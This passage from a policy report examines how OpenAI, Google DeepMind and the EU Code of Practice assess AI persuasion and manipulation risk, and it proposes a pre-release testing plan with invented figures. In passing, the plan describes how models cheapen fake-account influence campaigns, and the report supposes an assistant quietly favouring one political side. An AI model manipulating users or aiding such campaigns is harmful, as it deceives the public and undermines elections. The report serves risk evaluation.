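In April 2025, OpenAI limited the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet them, but doesn't explain how it judged each one. The last column below is this report's assessment, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

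| Criterion | Meaning | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | Possibly; propaganda has increased violence where there was already conflict |
| Measurable | Tests closely track the potential for that harm | Not yet; existing tests disagree and mostly score individuals |
| Severe | The harm reaches the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage | Rarely; a manipulated election wouldn't count by itself |
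| Net new | The harm wasn't possible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Unclear; governments already fabricated posts on a huge scale, but AI makes it cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Sometimes; trust may erode slowly, but an election is hard to rerun |

OpenAI's stated reason was that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

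*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collects reactions to the decision. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given models' growing persuasive power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems approach them. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

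The defense is right that persuasion risk is hard to measure, but that is a reason to develop better tests. Such work could fall under the framework's "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track, but persuasion isn't one of them either. The severity criterion also excludes much of the potential harm by definition, because it covers deaths, injuries and financial losses but not damage to elections.

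OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework names harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, and it describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would change again, for reasons that concerned cybersecurity, alignment and monitoring, not persuasion.

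### What Google DeepMind and the EU require

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to make a documented case that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

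The first half of that definition requires a test of individuals, such as the company's own manipulation study. The second half requires an estimate of harm across a population, but the framework doesn't specify how to make one. The definition also seems to leave out AI-written posts, because it covers only interactions with the model. King says the company plans to study audio, video, images and models that can act on their own. Studying such models could bring its tests closer to real operations.

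In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the population. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. *Code of Practice* (unofficial copy by Zacherl, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This could include an operation aimed at a few diplomats, which would score very low on the Breakout Scale. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that developers of the most advanced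 models must always assess this risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Signatories to the Code commit to evaluating the model, estimating its risk, monitoring it after release and setting criteria for acceptable risk. They must use those criteria to decide whether to proceed. Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, is therefore only part of what the Code requires. But the Code doesn't specify how large an attitude shift or fall in turnout would be unacceptable. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticizes the wording as too abstract and asks for specific threats, such as vote suppression. Otherwise, a developer could meet the requirement with a conversation test that doesn't measure turnout.

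Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse can reveal a failed safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the operators would have done as well with another company's model.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the harm a release would add to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose an operator can download an open model that shifts people's views by 10 points, and a new model shifts them by 11. Releasing the new model would add 1 point to what the operator can already do, although a comparison with no AI would show an 11-point effect.

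The frameworks use both comparisons. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but it may consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may relax safeguards in its tracked categories if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and still protect its model better than the competitor.

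Measuring only marginal risk can miss a gradual increase. If each of ten releases is 1 point more persuasive than the one before, none of them adds much, but the last is 10 points more persuasive than the model that preceded the first. The EU Code partly prevents this. A developer can get a lighter assessment if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", but the reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have been through a full assessment, so a model that got the lighter assessment can't become the reference for the next one. Developers could apply the same principle to persuasion by comparing each new model with a fixed older model as well as with the best open one.

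### What can a developer test before release?

No test before release can predict the total effect of releasing a model, because the developer can't know in advance who will run a campaign, how a platform will rank the posts or what the audience already believes. If turnout later falls, all of these may have contributed, along with the weather and the candidates.

A developer can, however, hold the operators, platform and audience constant and change only the model:

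*model's contribution = result with the new model − result with the best available alternative*

This gives a conditional answer, such as "the same team reaches twice as many people with this model". It isolates the part the developer controls, but doesn't show how likely such a campaign is.

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Before it sees any results, it sets the thresholds in the table below. The numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would require judging how much harm is acceptable.

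| Test | Harm covered | Comparison | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual trial | Attitude change; division between groups; not voting | Neutral chat, the company's older model and the best open model | Attitude shift at least 3 points larger than with the open model, gap between groups at least 6 points wider, or turnout at least 5 points lower |
| Group trial | False social proof that spreads to people who never saw the fake comments | Comments written by the open model | Error in perceived support at least 4 points larger |
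| Simulation | Reach and coordination of a network of fake accounts | The same campaign run by the older and open models | Reach at least doubles under every feed rule tested |
| Operator test | Cheaper campaigns of any kind, including distraction | Teams with the open model and teams without AI | Teams produce at least twice as many usable fake accounts |
| Monitoring after release | Harms that the tests missed or that build up slowly | Misuse of the older model; regular public surveys | Operators get around the safeguards, or an operation spreads to mainstream media |

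The company runs the tests first on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and then on the public version, to see how much the safeguards help. Under the EU Code, testers should be as skilled as likely misusers at drawing out a model's full capabilities.

**The individual trial** has four groups of about 1,570 people each, enough to detect a 3-point difference between any two groups if attitudes have a standard deviation of 30. The older model shifts attitudes by 9 points, the open model by 10 and the new model by 11. In two more trials of the same size, the models are instructed to turn two groups in society against each other or to discourage voting. These trials show no difference between the models large enough to matter, though they could miss a 2-point fall in turnout.

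**The group trial** uses the forum design from the earlier plan. The new model writes the ten fabricated comments in 67 forums, and the open model writes them in another 67. The new model's comments mislead the other members by 0.5 points more, with a 95 percent interval from −2.3 to 3.3. The company can therefore rule out the 4-point difference that would have changed its decision.

**The simulation** uses the same artificial public for each model and changes only the software that runs the fake accounts. If the new model also simulated the public, the company couldn't tell whether the operators had improved or their audience had become easier to fool. The campaign reaches 10 percent of users with the open model and 24 percent with the new one, and the new model at least doubles the campaign's reach under every feed rule. Artificial users are a poor guide to real ones, so the company treats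 the result as a reason to examine the model's help to operators more closely, not as an estimate of real reach.

In **the operator test**, teams of volunteers have one day to prepare a campaign for an invented cause on a closed platform. Moderators who don't know which tools the teams used then look for the fake accounts. They miss an average of 40 accounts per team when the teams work without AI, 200 when they use the open model and 600 when they use the new model. Each team is one observation, so the company needs dozens of teams, but the threefold increase over the open model is well above its threshold.

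The new model is barely more convincing than the open one, but it makes a large campaign much cheaper. Training it to argue less well would do little to raise that cost. The company could instead limit the bulk creation of fake identities, verify customers who generate large numbers of posts, and repeat the operator test with these safeguards. If the number of accounts falls from 600 to 220, the company could release the model and monitor it. If the number stays at 600, it should delay the release or restrict access. If the company had relied on an attitude score, it would have released the model without any of these safeguards.

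Cost makes it hard to run all five tests on every model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered approach that reserves the most rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for some models. That is sensible as long as models with low persuasion scores still get the operator test. In this example, skipping it because of a low score would have ended the assessment after the first test.

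**Monitoring** can then check the assumptions behind the decision. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests. If the company finds operators getting around its limits, it can tighten them or suspend a feature. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before an open release, the company therefore has to justify its decision with test results, without relying on later monitoring. Other companies would also use the newly released model as the open alternative when measuring their own marginal risk.

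### Should developers leave this to platforms and regulators?

There are good reasons to do so. Platforms can remove fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts. An operator who can't use one company's model can switch to an open one. Elected governments also have a better claim than AI companies to decide what counts as interference in an election. A developer that tried to prevent every political effect might end up blocking ordinary campaigners, or chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. Google DeepMind similarly recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, arguing that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

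These are good reasons not to make developers responsible for predicting election results, but weaker reasons not to test what a model adds to a campaign. Before release, only the developer can give testers a version without refusals. By the time a platform discovers 600 new fake accounts per team, it is too late to influence the release. Regulators also need someone to produce the measurements they base their rules on.

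When persuasion happens inside a chatbot, the developer often runs the platform too. If an assistant used by millions of people quietly favors one side, no social media company will see the conversations. But the developer can measure both reach and persuasion, so uncertainty about platforms is much less of an excuse.
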